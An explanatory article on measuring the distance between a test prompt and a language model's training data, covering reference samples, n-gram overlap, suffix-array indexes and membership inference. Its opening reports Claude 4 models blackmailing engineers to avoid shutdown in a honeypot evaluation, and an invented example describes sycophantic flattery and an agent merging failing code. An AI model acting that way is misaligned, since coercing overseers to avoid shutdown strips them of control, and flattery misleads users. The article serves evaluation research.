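# Measuring how far a test input lies from a language model's training data

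## What is being measured, and from which training data

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely by choosing the text it trains on. When a model misbehaves, for instance by praising poor work, they often train it further on examples of better behaviour. If it then passes a test that uses only prompts resembling those examples, it may have learned only the examples themselves. Prompts unlike the examples make a harder test, but testers cannot say how hard without a measure of the difference. Researchers have several such measures, most of which compare a test input with some body of training text.

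*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the problem arose at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown in a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that gives a model the chance to misbehave. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on synthetic scenarios that closely resembled the evaluation. Training on transcripts in which the assistant passed up the chance to misbehave cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Using transcripts in which the assistant was also more likely to reason about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%. But training on scenarios that resembled the evaluation did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A different dataset, one twenty-eighth the size and made up only of conversations in which users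 ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, brought the same improvement on the evaluation. The resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues consider the advice data much further from the evaluation than the look-alike scenarios are, because the user faces the dilemma in the advice data and the AI faces it in the evaluation. That seems reasonable, though it rests on a description of the scenes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language models on new material, found many studies that had less to go on and assumed a difference between training and test data without checking it. Some of the researchers had no access to the training data, while others had access but published no extensive analysis of it.

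### Basic terms

Language models read text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A fixed procedure splits every document into tokens, and models are trained on them in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines pretraining as the initial and most compute-intensive stage, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. A language model does this by predicting the next token across a vast corpus. In post-training, developers then refine the model's behaviour with demonstrations, human preferences and rewards. The training distribution for a given stage is the mix of texts and tasks the model is trained on in that stage.

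A behavioural fix is extra training meant to remove one unwanted behaviour, and the fix data are the examples used in that training. The reference sample is the set of texts from which a test input's distance is measured, and it may be real training data or a stand-in.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that similar texts get nearby lists. The AUROC of a distance score is the chance that it ranks a random text from outside the reference as further away than a random text from inside it. A score that always gets the order right has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

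### Four references

"Out-of-distribution" means unlike the training distribution in some stated respect, and the term is incomplete until someone names the distribution. An assistant that has received a behavioural fix has four candidate training distributions.

The pretraining corpus is the largest set of training data. *Contextures* (2025) argues that pretraining sets are so big that they are very likely to contain any test sample, so theorists need only study changes in how common each kind of text is. This can hardly be true of exact sentences, since people write new ones all the time, but it is more plausible for kinds of text, though hard to check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the pretraining mixture is usually opaque, so it is difficult to state what it covers. A model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when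 the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

The post-training mix is smaller and closer to the assistant's behaviour, but outsiders can rarely inspect it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) notes that the alignment pipelines of most available instruction-tuned models are not public. The fix dataset is smaller still, and the people who made the fix already have it. These data are the natural starting point for checking whether a pass reflects more than the examples in the fix.

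Another possible reference is deployment traffic, the prompts that users send to the model. It need not be training data, although developers often train on it. A test input's distance from this traffic helps show whether the test resembles the model's actual use. The traffic also changes over time, because users adapt their prompts to the model's responses.

An input can be close to one of these references and far from another. A question about a Python error message resembles many texts in any large web corpus but none in a set of fix data about student essays. The blackmail evaluation may be a more serious case. Kutasov and colleagues report that, at the time of Claude 4, the vast majority of the data that taught the model to be helpful and harmless was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. The evaluation was therefore far from that data, but arguably close to the pretraining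 data, which includes a good deal of science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining where safety data are sparse. In support, they report that misbehaviour rose when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and fell after training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs. Neither result involves a measured distance. If the hypothesis is right, a tester who had measured distance only from the pretraining corpus would have judged the evaluation familiar.

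### Why distance comes in degrees

For language models, "new" cannot usefully be defined as lying outside the support of a distribution, which is the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. This would be the simplest definition, but it does not separate familiar texts from new ones.

Older language models estimated probabilities by counting, so some texts fell outside their support, meaning they had zero probability. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* gives the example of "Moby read a book", which gets zero probability from raw counts over a tiny training set. A speech recognition system using those counts would never output that sentence, however clear the recording. Engineers therefore "smoothed" the counts so that no text had zero probability.

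Modern networks get the same result from their final step, the softmax. The network gives every token *w* in its vocabulary a score *z*(*w*), and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*v*)), where the sum runs over all tokens *v*.

*On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) explains that no token gets zero probability, because the exponential function never equals zero. The probability of a whole text is a product of such terms, so it also stays above zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's support therefore includes token sequences that cannot occur in its training data. The tokenizer always cuts a given string the same way, but many other token sequences can spell the same string. The string "Hello, world" can be spelled in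 hundreds of ways. Only one of them can occur in training data, however large the corpus, yet the model gives some probability to all the rest.

Using the literal list of training texts instead produces the opposite failure, since almost any prompt of reasonable length will be missing from it. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) solves the same difficulty in a proof with a threshold, replacing "probability zero" with "probability at most κ" for a chosen κ. This restores a yes-or-no answer, but the answer depends on κ, and the probability itself is more informative.

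Experimenters can sometimes control how far a test input lies from the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. A model trained from scratch on those stories alone has seen essentially no typos, so the experimenters can vary the distance by changing the percentage of words they misspell in a test story. They chose this toy setting because true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for a model with massive pretraining.

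Inputs can differ from the training data in direction as well as distance. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* pictures the training data as an island and uses fork recognition as an example. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake on the island, because no training example matches it but there are examples on both sides. A six-tined fork is in a bay, since its material and shape are ordinary but its number of tines is beyond the training range. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below is out at sea. The essay places most evaluations near the island's edge, technically out-of-distribution "but not by much". This is an impression unsupported by measurement, and a graded distance ought to settle claims of this kind.

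### One input, or two sets of inputs

Papers use the word "distance" for two different quantities. One belongs to a single input *x* and a reference sample *S*. A simple version is the distance from *x* to its nearest neighbour in *S*:

*d*(*x*, *S*) = the smallest value of dist(*x*, *s*) over all texts *s* in *S*.

The other is a divergence between two whole collections. The standard example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions *p* and *q* is

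KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)], summed over every possible text *x*.

The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* agree everywhere, and it grows when *p* often produces texts to which *q* assigns low probability. Nobody can compute the sum for human language, so researchers estimate divergences from samples.

The two quantities can give very different results. If a test suite holds 990 prompts that closely resemble the fix data and ten that resemble nothing in it, the divergence will be small, even though those ten may be the only prompts worth running. If a suite instead holds a thousand light rewordings of one item of fix data, every prompt has a near neighbour, but the divergence is large because the suite leaves out everything else in the fix data.

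*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) mainly compares sets of prompts rather than individual ones. It uses real prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million user queries to OpenAI models, to form 192 pairs of training and test sets that differ in date, type of user or location. Each set contains a thousand prompts. One of the paper's measures, MAUVE, sorts the embeddings of both sets into bins and compares how the sets are distributed across them; lower values mean less overlap. Random pairs of sets averaged 0.96, compared with 0.54 for sets from different periods, 0.61 for different user groups and 0.05 for different places. Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English, but their sample prompt from Paris is in French, so differences in language may account for part of the low score for location.

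A second measure in the same study gives each text a "depth", meaning how representative it is of a set, and then summarises the depths. A tester examining one puzzling honeypot needs a per-text number like depth, while a developer checking whether this month's traffic still resembles the fine-tuning prompts needs the summary.

Seegmiller and Preum also had GPT-4o compare the answers of models trained on shifted prompts with those of models trained on data matched to the test. The models trained on earlier months lost 44% of comparisons and those trained on other user groups lost 88%, although MAUVE measured slightly less divergence between user groups than between time periods. The design may explain some of this difference, because the matched models in the time comparison were trained on a pool that included the earlier months, whereas the user groups were separate. Within the time comparison,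 greater divergence went with worse performance. Even so, these results are a reason for caution about using divergence to predict behaviour across different kinds of change.

### New inputs and new right answers

Everything so far concerns inputs, but the correct output for a given input can also change. Statisticians write the joint probability of an input *x* and its correct output *y* as *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*). When only *p*(*x*) changes, the test inputs are unfamiliar but the rule for answering them stays the same; this is called covariate shift. When *p*(*y*|*x*) changes, the same input has a different correct output. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. That survey calls the change "label shift" and gives "concept shift" as a synonym. *Reliable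 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the two separately and uses "concept shift" for a change in *p*(*y*|*x*), so readers have to check which usage a paper follows.

A distance between inputs cannot detect a change in the correct response to the same input. If a developer rewrites its policy on medical questions, the correct response to an old prompt may change even though the prompt is identical and its distance is therefore zero. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) make a related point about shifts in general in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They divide a shift into observable and unobservable parts and argue that established methods deal only with the observable part.

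Some of the missing context can be added to the text. If "mascara review" is placed before "it doesn't run", the input visibly changes along with the answer. For a tester, this means measuring everything the model receives, including standing instructions and tool output, not just the user's last message.

### Three tests to rank

The following example is invented. A developer finds that its assistant flatters users about their work, a form of what researchers call sycophancy, and trains it to give honest assessments. One item of the fix data pairs a candid review with this prompt:

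"Please review my essay. I think it is ready to submit."

Three tests follow the training. Each comes with a piece of work that has serious faults.

- Test P is a paraphrase: "Could you look over my essay? I believe it can be handed in."
- Test Q adds one word to the original: "Please review my essay. I think it is not ready to submit."
- Test R puts the model to work as an agent with access to a code repository. A developer writes: "The export feature is finished and all its tests pass. Please merge it." The claim is false, and the agent can open the test log that shows the failures.

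In every case, the core of an honest response is to report the faults, but what counts as flattery varies more. In P, as in the original prompt, the flattering reply agrees with the user. In Q, a model could flatter by contradicting the user and calling the essay splendid, or it could echo the user's doubt without reading closely and happen to be correct. In R, the failure might be a merge without any praise.

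Which of P, Q and R is nearest to the item of fix data, and which is farthest? Your ranking is worth writing down now, with the reason for it.

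## Finding a reference sample when the data are vast or private

To rank P, Q and R against a single item of fix data, a tester needs only that item. Measuring distance from a whole training stage requires the texts of that stage, which few testers have. The others can use one of several substitutes, from the developer's own records down to guesses based on the finished model.

### The developer's own records

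A developer can usually compare a test input with every item of its fix data, and the data from the later training stages are also manageable. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes for OLMo 2, a model with public training data. Its post-training used 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning (in which a model learns to imitate written answers), 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. But the pretraining mix takes up 22.4 terabytes, and comparing a test input with all of it takes a lot of computation, so a tester may search only a sample.

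Suppose the corpus contains *k* documents relevant to a test input and the tester searches a random fraction *f* of it. Each relevant document has a chance of 1 − *f* of falling outside the sample, so the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If the corpus holds *k* relevant documents, a random sample of 1% of it (*f* = 1%) has a 1% chance of including at least one of them when *k* = 1, 50% when *k* = 69 and 63% when *k* = 100. The chance reaches 95% only at about *k* = 300. If a search of the sample finds nothing, the corpus may still hold dozens of relevant documents.

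A few dozen documents can be enough for a model to learn a fact, and a small sample of the training data can miss them all. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact appear together in the pretraining data of OLMo-7B. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time after five worked examples in the prompt. A 1% sample has a 19% chance of containing a pair that occurs 21 times, so a tester relying on that sample would probably conclude that the fact was absent from the training data.

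The distance computed from a reference sample is an upper limit on the true distance, because adding texts can lower the distance to the nearest neighbour but never raise it. Finding a near neighbour in the sample is therefore solid evidence that the input is familiar, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is novel. The formula assumes that the tester draws individual documents at random. If the relevant documents all sit in one file and the tester searches a random 1% of the files, the chance of finding any of them falls to 1%.

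In the invented example, suppose the developer's post-training mix contains 20 transcripts in which an agent declines to merge faulty code. A search of 1% of the mix would miss all 20 of them 82% of the time, and the developer might then report that test R is new to the model. Post-training mixes are small enough to search in full, so there is little excuse for searching only a sample.

### The data that reinforcement learning creates

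In supervised fine-tuning, the list of examples is the training data. Reinforcement learning is different, because the model also learns from texts that it writes during training. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, describe a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and each response *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The method then computes how far each reward stands above or below the group's average:

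*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The stored dataset may hold only the prompts and the correct answers. Barbero and colleagues point out that the published dataset therefore lacks the reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer.

This stage therefore has two possible references, the prompts and the transcripts, and they can give different distances. The invented assistant's prompts might include many coding tasks, which would put test R close to them, but only the transcripts would show whether the model was ever rewarded for merging code without opening the test log. A developer who wants to measure distance from the transcripts has to save them during training, along with their rewards, because the reward determines whether a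 nearby transcript made the model more or less likely to respond that way. Sampling from the finished model is a poor replacement, because training has made the penalised responses rare.

### Models with published data

Outsiders can also have complete records if they study a different model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares what the open model families publish. Pythia, which researchers often use for this kind of work, comes with only its pretraining data. OLMo 2 and its successor Olmo 3 come with the data for every stage, including mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected, higher-quality text. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a breakdown by source of its mid-training mix, which consists of 100 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 2.19 trillion.

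When training data are published, researchers can search them for exact phrases and for texts that match a test item in meaning. Searching by meaning can reveal considerable overlap that an exact search misses. Olmo 3's developers filtered evaluation material out of the mid-training mix, yet *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer, 2026) reports reworded equivalents of every item of one coding benchmark in the Olmo corpus.

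Open models also let researchers control what goes into training. Zhang and colleagues did all the post-training of the Olmo 3 base model themselves, using 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They first set aside 250 examples for each of four kinds of task. They could then be certain which texts the model had trained on and that the held-out texts came from the same sources.

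A tester could do the same with the flattery fix by training it into Olmo 3, saving every example and transcript, and measuring the distance of P, Q and R from each stage's data. The distances would be exact for that model. Applying them to a private assistant means assuming that its developer chose similar data. That assumption is more plausible for pretraining, where most developers draw on the web, than for post-training, where developers compete partly on their choice of data.

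### Public corpora as stand-ins

When a model's training data are private, a tester can measure distance from a public corpus instead. One candidate is Dolma, which contains three trillion tokens of English web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic text. *Dolma* (2024) explains that the corpus was released partly because the pretraining data behind commercial models are unavailable.

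A public corpus may stand in for the training data because large corpora resemble each other. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, note that developers commonly collect all the data available on the web, so independently assembled datasets overlap. They also measured how much wording recurs within the Pile, the corpus on which Pythia trained. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia passages also appear in the training documents, as do 76.9% of those in held-out GitHub code. A near neighbour in a public corpus is therefore reasonable evidence that a web-trained model has seen something similar.

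When a public corpus stands in for the private training data, failing to find a near neighbour for a test input is weaker evidence that the input is far from the training data, because the private corpus may include licensed books, synthetic text, other languages or newer pages. Stand-ins for post-training data are weaker still. The user prompts in WildChat can stand in for deployment traffic, but a company may train on very different data. Another company's fix data has no natural stand-in.

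### What the law makes developers publish

Disclosure rules have begun to make some information about private training data public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope and not technically detailed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form that covers the provider and the model, data sources (public and private datasets, scraped pages, user data, synthetic data), and processing steps such as the removal of illegal content.

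The obligation has applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement is due to begin in August 2026, and models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and, as of 12 January 2026, had found five published summaries, none from a major provider. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets and lets them give the number of data points in general ranges.

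Neither law requires disclosure of the texts themselves, so nobody can compute a distance from the disclosures, but they can help a tester choose a stand-in. If a summary names a public dataset, the tester can download it and measure the input's distance from that part of the real training data. The result is again an upper limit on the distance to the full training data, since the rest could contain something closer.

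### Text drawn from the model

The model can itself generate text that may resemble its training data. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These tokens make up the chat template, which developers typically introduce in post-training. If the model receives only the token that opens the user's turn, it generates a user message.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied this to Llama-3-Instruct, whose weights are public but whose post-training data are private. They repeated the step with two sizes of the model to collect 4 million prompts, and had the model answer each one. More than half of the prompts from the larger model were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. A base Llama model trained on the collection performed about as well as the official Llama-3-Instruct on some tasks,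 so the collection evidently contains much of what a model learns in post-training. The researchers could not check whether it contained real training examples, because they had nothing to compare it with.

Barbero and colleagues ran that check on OLMo 2. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version, starting from the opening of the chat template, and used embeddings to find the closest real fine-tuning example to each. After reading pairs at different levels of similarity, they set 0.95 as the threshold for calling a sample memorised. One generated arithmetic question differed from a real one mainly in its wrong answer options. The pair's embedding similarity was 0.986, but its similarity based on character edits was only 0.699, well under the 0.9 that researchers often require. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by characters would have undercounted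 the recovered data at least tenfold.

They also trained the smaller OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated examples instead of the real ones. It scored close to the original on most benchmarks, but 0.50 instead of 0.66 on one for instruction-following. The generated set probably contained too few instruction-following examples, and such gaps are the main worry about using a generated set as a reference sample. Some real examples had a close match among the million samples and others had none. Those reproduced most readily tended to exist in several versions or to resemble texts from earlier training stages.

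A high average similarity is weak evidence that a generated sample reflects post-training in particular. Samples that began with the chat template had a mean similarity of 0.892 to their nearest real example, but samples that began with only the start-of-document token, which gives no hint of a chat, still averaged 0.857.

For the flattery example, a tester could draw a few hundred thousand prompts from the fixed assistant and look for neighbours of P, Q and R. If the sample included requests to review an essay, P and Q would have near neighbours and could fairly be called familiar. If it included nothing like R, the reason might be that an empty user turn seldom leads the model to invent a code repository. The tester also needs to control the template. Companies that keep their weights private insert the markers themselves, so the method does not carry over directly to their models, though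 Barbero and colleagues think users might be able to imitate the markers.

The results for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. Barbero and colleagues sampled from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on a public set of problems, and the model reproduced some of them word for word. The probability of some training prompts rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before reinforcement learning to 10⁻⁵ after it. This is odd because the method rewards good answers and does not directly train the model to predict the questions. But the comparison covers only problems in the training set, and the probability of similar problems outside it may have risen too.

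*From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a small experiment with the missing control. The experiment mixed 64 mathematics problems into 640 training prompts and held out another 64. Reinforcement learning changed the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, by almost the same amount for both groups. The gap was under 0.01 nats (units of natural-log probability), compared with 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The model had learned about the kind of problem but very little about the particular problems. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) does find traces of particular prompts, but as a shift in the range of answers the model gives to them rather than in its loss.

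### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Such experiments are a form of membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. A tester might use them to check a public dataset that stands in for private training data. If the dataset were shown to be part of the private mix, it would be a much better reference sample.

The simplest method computes the model's loss on a text *x*, L(*x*), and classifies *x* as training data if L(*x*) is below a threshold λ. It relies on models predicting memorized text unusually well. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so other methods compare the loss with that of a second model, or with how much a file-compression program can shrink the text.

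Duan and colleagues tried five methods on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, using the Pile's training and test sets. Outside GitHub code, where the best AUROC was about 0.72, no method reached 0.6. They attribute the failure partly to the size of the pretraining corpus. The model trains on most of it only about once, so it retains little of any one document. The methods worked better on models that had made several passes over their data. The other cause is the overlap in wording described above. When a third of a held-out passage already appears in the training set in pieces, it is hard to class the passage as text the model wasn't trained on.

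Duan and colleagues also changed a few tokens in texts that the model had trained on. The membership inference methods then classified these texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. Membership inference is therefore of limited use for measuring distance. For example, test P rewords an item of the fix data, so a perfect detector would correctly report that the model had not trained on P, and the tester would learn nothing about how close P is to the training data.

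Some earlier work had reported much better detection, but later researchers showed that the benchmark it used, WikiMIA, was measuring changes in Wikipedia. WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench* that a classifier with no access to any language model could separate the two groups by their vocabulary. It caught 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones, far better than the best published method.

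Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using Pythia, whose developers shuffled the training data and released intermediate versions of the models. Because of the shuffling, the texts used just before and just after a given training step differ only by chance. In this comparison, none of six methods did significantly better than guessing for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Stronger methods do find a signal, but they require a great deal of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 small models on random halves of a dataset, so that each text was in the training data of some models but not others. They then compared a target model's loss on each text with the losses of both groups. The AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models trained for one pass over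 their data. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when training made two passes over half as much data. Only a large laboratory could do this for a current commercial model, and the gain would be modest.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 extend the question to later training stages. Shi and colleagues report a best average AUROC of 0.68 across all stages of OLMo 2, with curated mathematics the easiest to detect. Zhang and colleagues report 0.529 for the best method on their post-trained versions of Olmo 3. Shi and colleagues discarded any unseen text with 20% or more of its 13-word runs in the training corpus, whereas Zhang and colleagues split their data at random. Duan and colleagues found earlier that unseen texts with little overlap are easier to tell apart, so the higher figure may partly reflect distance from the corpus rather than membership. Shi and colleagues checked that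 vocabulary alone could not separate their two groups, but this would not catch differences in longer phrases.

Two results are more encouraging. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the methods work when they pool evidence over many documents, which suits a tester who wants to know about a whole dataset. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to push a model into reconstructing candidate texts, on the theory that it will more easily reconstruct those it was trained on. The best result, 98.4%, was for a model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Long transcripts that a model has imitated closely may be easier to detect than ordinary web pages, so success in this one favourable setting is weak evidence that the method would work on an unknown mix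 of texts.

### Estimating the mix from tokenizers and internal activations

Researchers can estimate what kinds of text went into a private corpus without recovering any of the texts. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Data Mixture Inference* by using the tokenizer, which many companies publish even when they keep the model private. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in its training text, and records the order of the joins. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd pair joined is a semicolon followed by a line break, a sign that the training text included a lot of computer code.

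Each step gives a set of inequalities. Let *α*ᵢ be the unknown share of category *i*, such as French or Python, and let *c*ᵢ(*p*) be the frequency of pair *p* in a sample of that category after all the earlier joins. If the tokenizer joined pair *m* next, then

Σ *α*ᵢ *c*ᵢ(*m*) ≥ Σ *α*ᵢ *c*ᵢ(*p*) for every other pair *p*, where the sums run over the categories.

With thousands of steps, the inequalities allow only a narrow range of shares, and a standard optimisation method finds the shares that violate them least. Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was a few hundredths of a percentage point for mixtures of five languages and a little over one point for mixtures of five kinds of English source, such as books and web pages. They also applied the method to commercial tokenizers, and estimated that the training text was 39% non-English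 for GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 60% code for GPT-3.5's.

These shares describe the tokenizer's training text, which can differ greatly from the model's. Llama 3's developers, for example, copied the first 100,000 joins from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so only the remaining 27,744 reflect their own choices. The method also gives no information about post-training. A tester could still use the shares to reweight a public corpus before computing a divergence between collections. Reweighting matters less for the distance to a nearest neighbour, which depends on whether the corpus contains a similar text at all.

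Merullo and colleagues estimate how many times a particular name occurs in the pretraining data from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they fit a simple linear formula that maps the activations for a musician to those for the instrument. The formula tends to work well when the pairs occur together often in the training data. They therefore used OLMo-7B, for which they knew the true counts, to train a separate statistical model that predicts counts from how well the formulas work.

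For relations not used to fit the method, its prediction of how often a name occurs in the training data was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. On GPT-J, a model with different training data, it was that close 65% of the time, against 31% for always guessing the average. The errors can be very large. For the constellation Boötes, it predicted 974,550 occurrences when the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, who occurs 27,094 times, it predicted 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The method also needs the model's weights and covers only names that appear in simple facts. It might estimate how often a well-known programming language is mentioned in the training data, but not how often someone in the data asks for an honest opinion and gets one.

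## Counting shared words and phrases

With a reference sample in hand, a tester can begin by counting the phrases that a test input shares with it. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, so "review my essay" is a 3-gram, or trigram. A text of *L* words contains *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams. The n-gram overlap is the share of them that occur somewhere in the reference sample, and the n-novelty is the share that do not:

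n-novelty = (number of the text's n-grams that never occur in the sample) / (*L* − *n* + 1).

In the invented example, the item of fix data reads "Please review my essay. I think it is ready to submit." If the tester ignores case and punctuation, it has 11 words and 9 trigrams. Test Q adds the word "not" and has 10 trigrams. Seven of them also occur in the fix item, so the overlap is 70%. The other three are "it is not", "is not ready" and "not ready to". Test P, the paraphrase, has 11 trigrams. Only "my essay I" matches, for an overlap of 9%, and it matches only because the tester ignores the question mark in the middle of it. Test R, the coding task, shares no trigrams with the fix item.

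By this count, therefore, the prompt that makes the opposite claim is close to the fix item, and the paraphrase is nearly as far from it as the coding task is. Anyone who ranked P nearest because it means the same thing was comparing meaning rather than wording.

### How the settings change the result

The figures depend heavily on *n*:

| *n* | Q | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 12 (92%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
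| 2 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0 of 12 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 0 of 11 |
| 5 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Counting single words makes P and R look about equally related to the fix item, because R happens to contain "is", "please" and "it". From *n* = 9 upwards, all three tests look completely new. Developers who search training data for leaked benchmark questions often use 13-grams. A setting designed for long documents can be useless for short prompts such as Q, which has only 12 words and so contains no 13-grams.

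When the units are tokens, the measurement also depends on the tokenizer. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports that the model's tokenizer uses 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, while another uses 4.17. A run of eight tokens therefore covers about four Arabic words with the first tokenizer and fewer than two with the second.

Very common phrases also distort the count. "I think it is" appears in all sorts of text, so finding it in both an input and the fix data is poor evidence that they are similar. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a public training dataset, deals with this by deleting common English words ("stop words") and standard exam instructions before comparing 13-grams. But lists of stop words often include "not". Using such a list makes Q identical to the fix item, because it removes the one word that reverses Q's meaning.

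A gentler remedy is to give rare phrases more weight. The Jais 3 developers used decon, a tool written for *Olmo 3*, which looks up n-grams at regular intervals in the training text, extends each match as far as it goes, and scores the overlap by how rare the matched text is. They kept the default threshold of 0.8. False positives remain common in some data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that an overlap filter removed 17% of one multilingual fine-tuning set, about 60,000 examples, most of them false positives.

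### Finding a phrase in a trillion tokens

Comparing a prompt with one item of fix data needs no special tools, but scanning a trillion tokens for every phrase would be impractical. The usual solution is to sort the corpus once into a suffix array.

A suffix is the text from a given position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, sorted alphabetically by suffix. Suppose the corpus is just the 11-word fix item, with its words numbered from 1 to 11. The first five suffixes in alphabetical order begin "essay I think", "I think it", "is ready to", "it is ready" and "my essay I", so the array begins 4, 5, 8, 7, 3.

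To look up "it is", the search starts in the middle of the list, at "please review my". Since "it is" comes earlier in the alphabet, the search drops the second half. The middle of what remains is "is ready to", which comes before "it is". The next entry is "it is ready", which begins with the phrase.

Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 40 comparisons are enough for a trillion tokens. All the suffixes that begin with a given phrase sit next to each other, so finding the first and last of them is enough to count the phrase's occurrences. The same array works for phrases of any length.

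Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built such an index for several public corpora, including Dolma and the Pile. It takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the array. The index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took up about 10 terabytes and was built on one machine in two days. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, with the index on disk and no graphics processor. A plain table of five-token counts for the same corpus would take 28 terabytes and could not be used to count longer phrases.

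*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) introduced Rusty-DAWG, which uses a network of states connected by arrows, each labelled with text from the corpus. The search reads the query one token at a time and follows the matching arrow. If no arrow matches, it drops tokens from the start of the matched phrase until the next token can extend what remains. For each position in the query, this gives the length of the longest phrase ending there that occurs in the corpus.

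Their toy example treats letters as tokens and uses "hello" and "world" as the corpus. For the query "lloyd", the longest matches ending at each letter have lengths 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. These five lengths give the novelty for every *n*. One of the five letters is new, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both runs of four. The search time does not depend on the size of the corpus, whereas with a suffix array it grows slowly. However, the index takes 29 bytes per token, compared with 7 for a suffix array.

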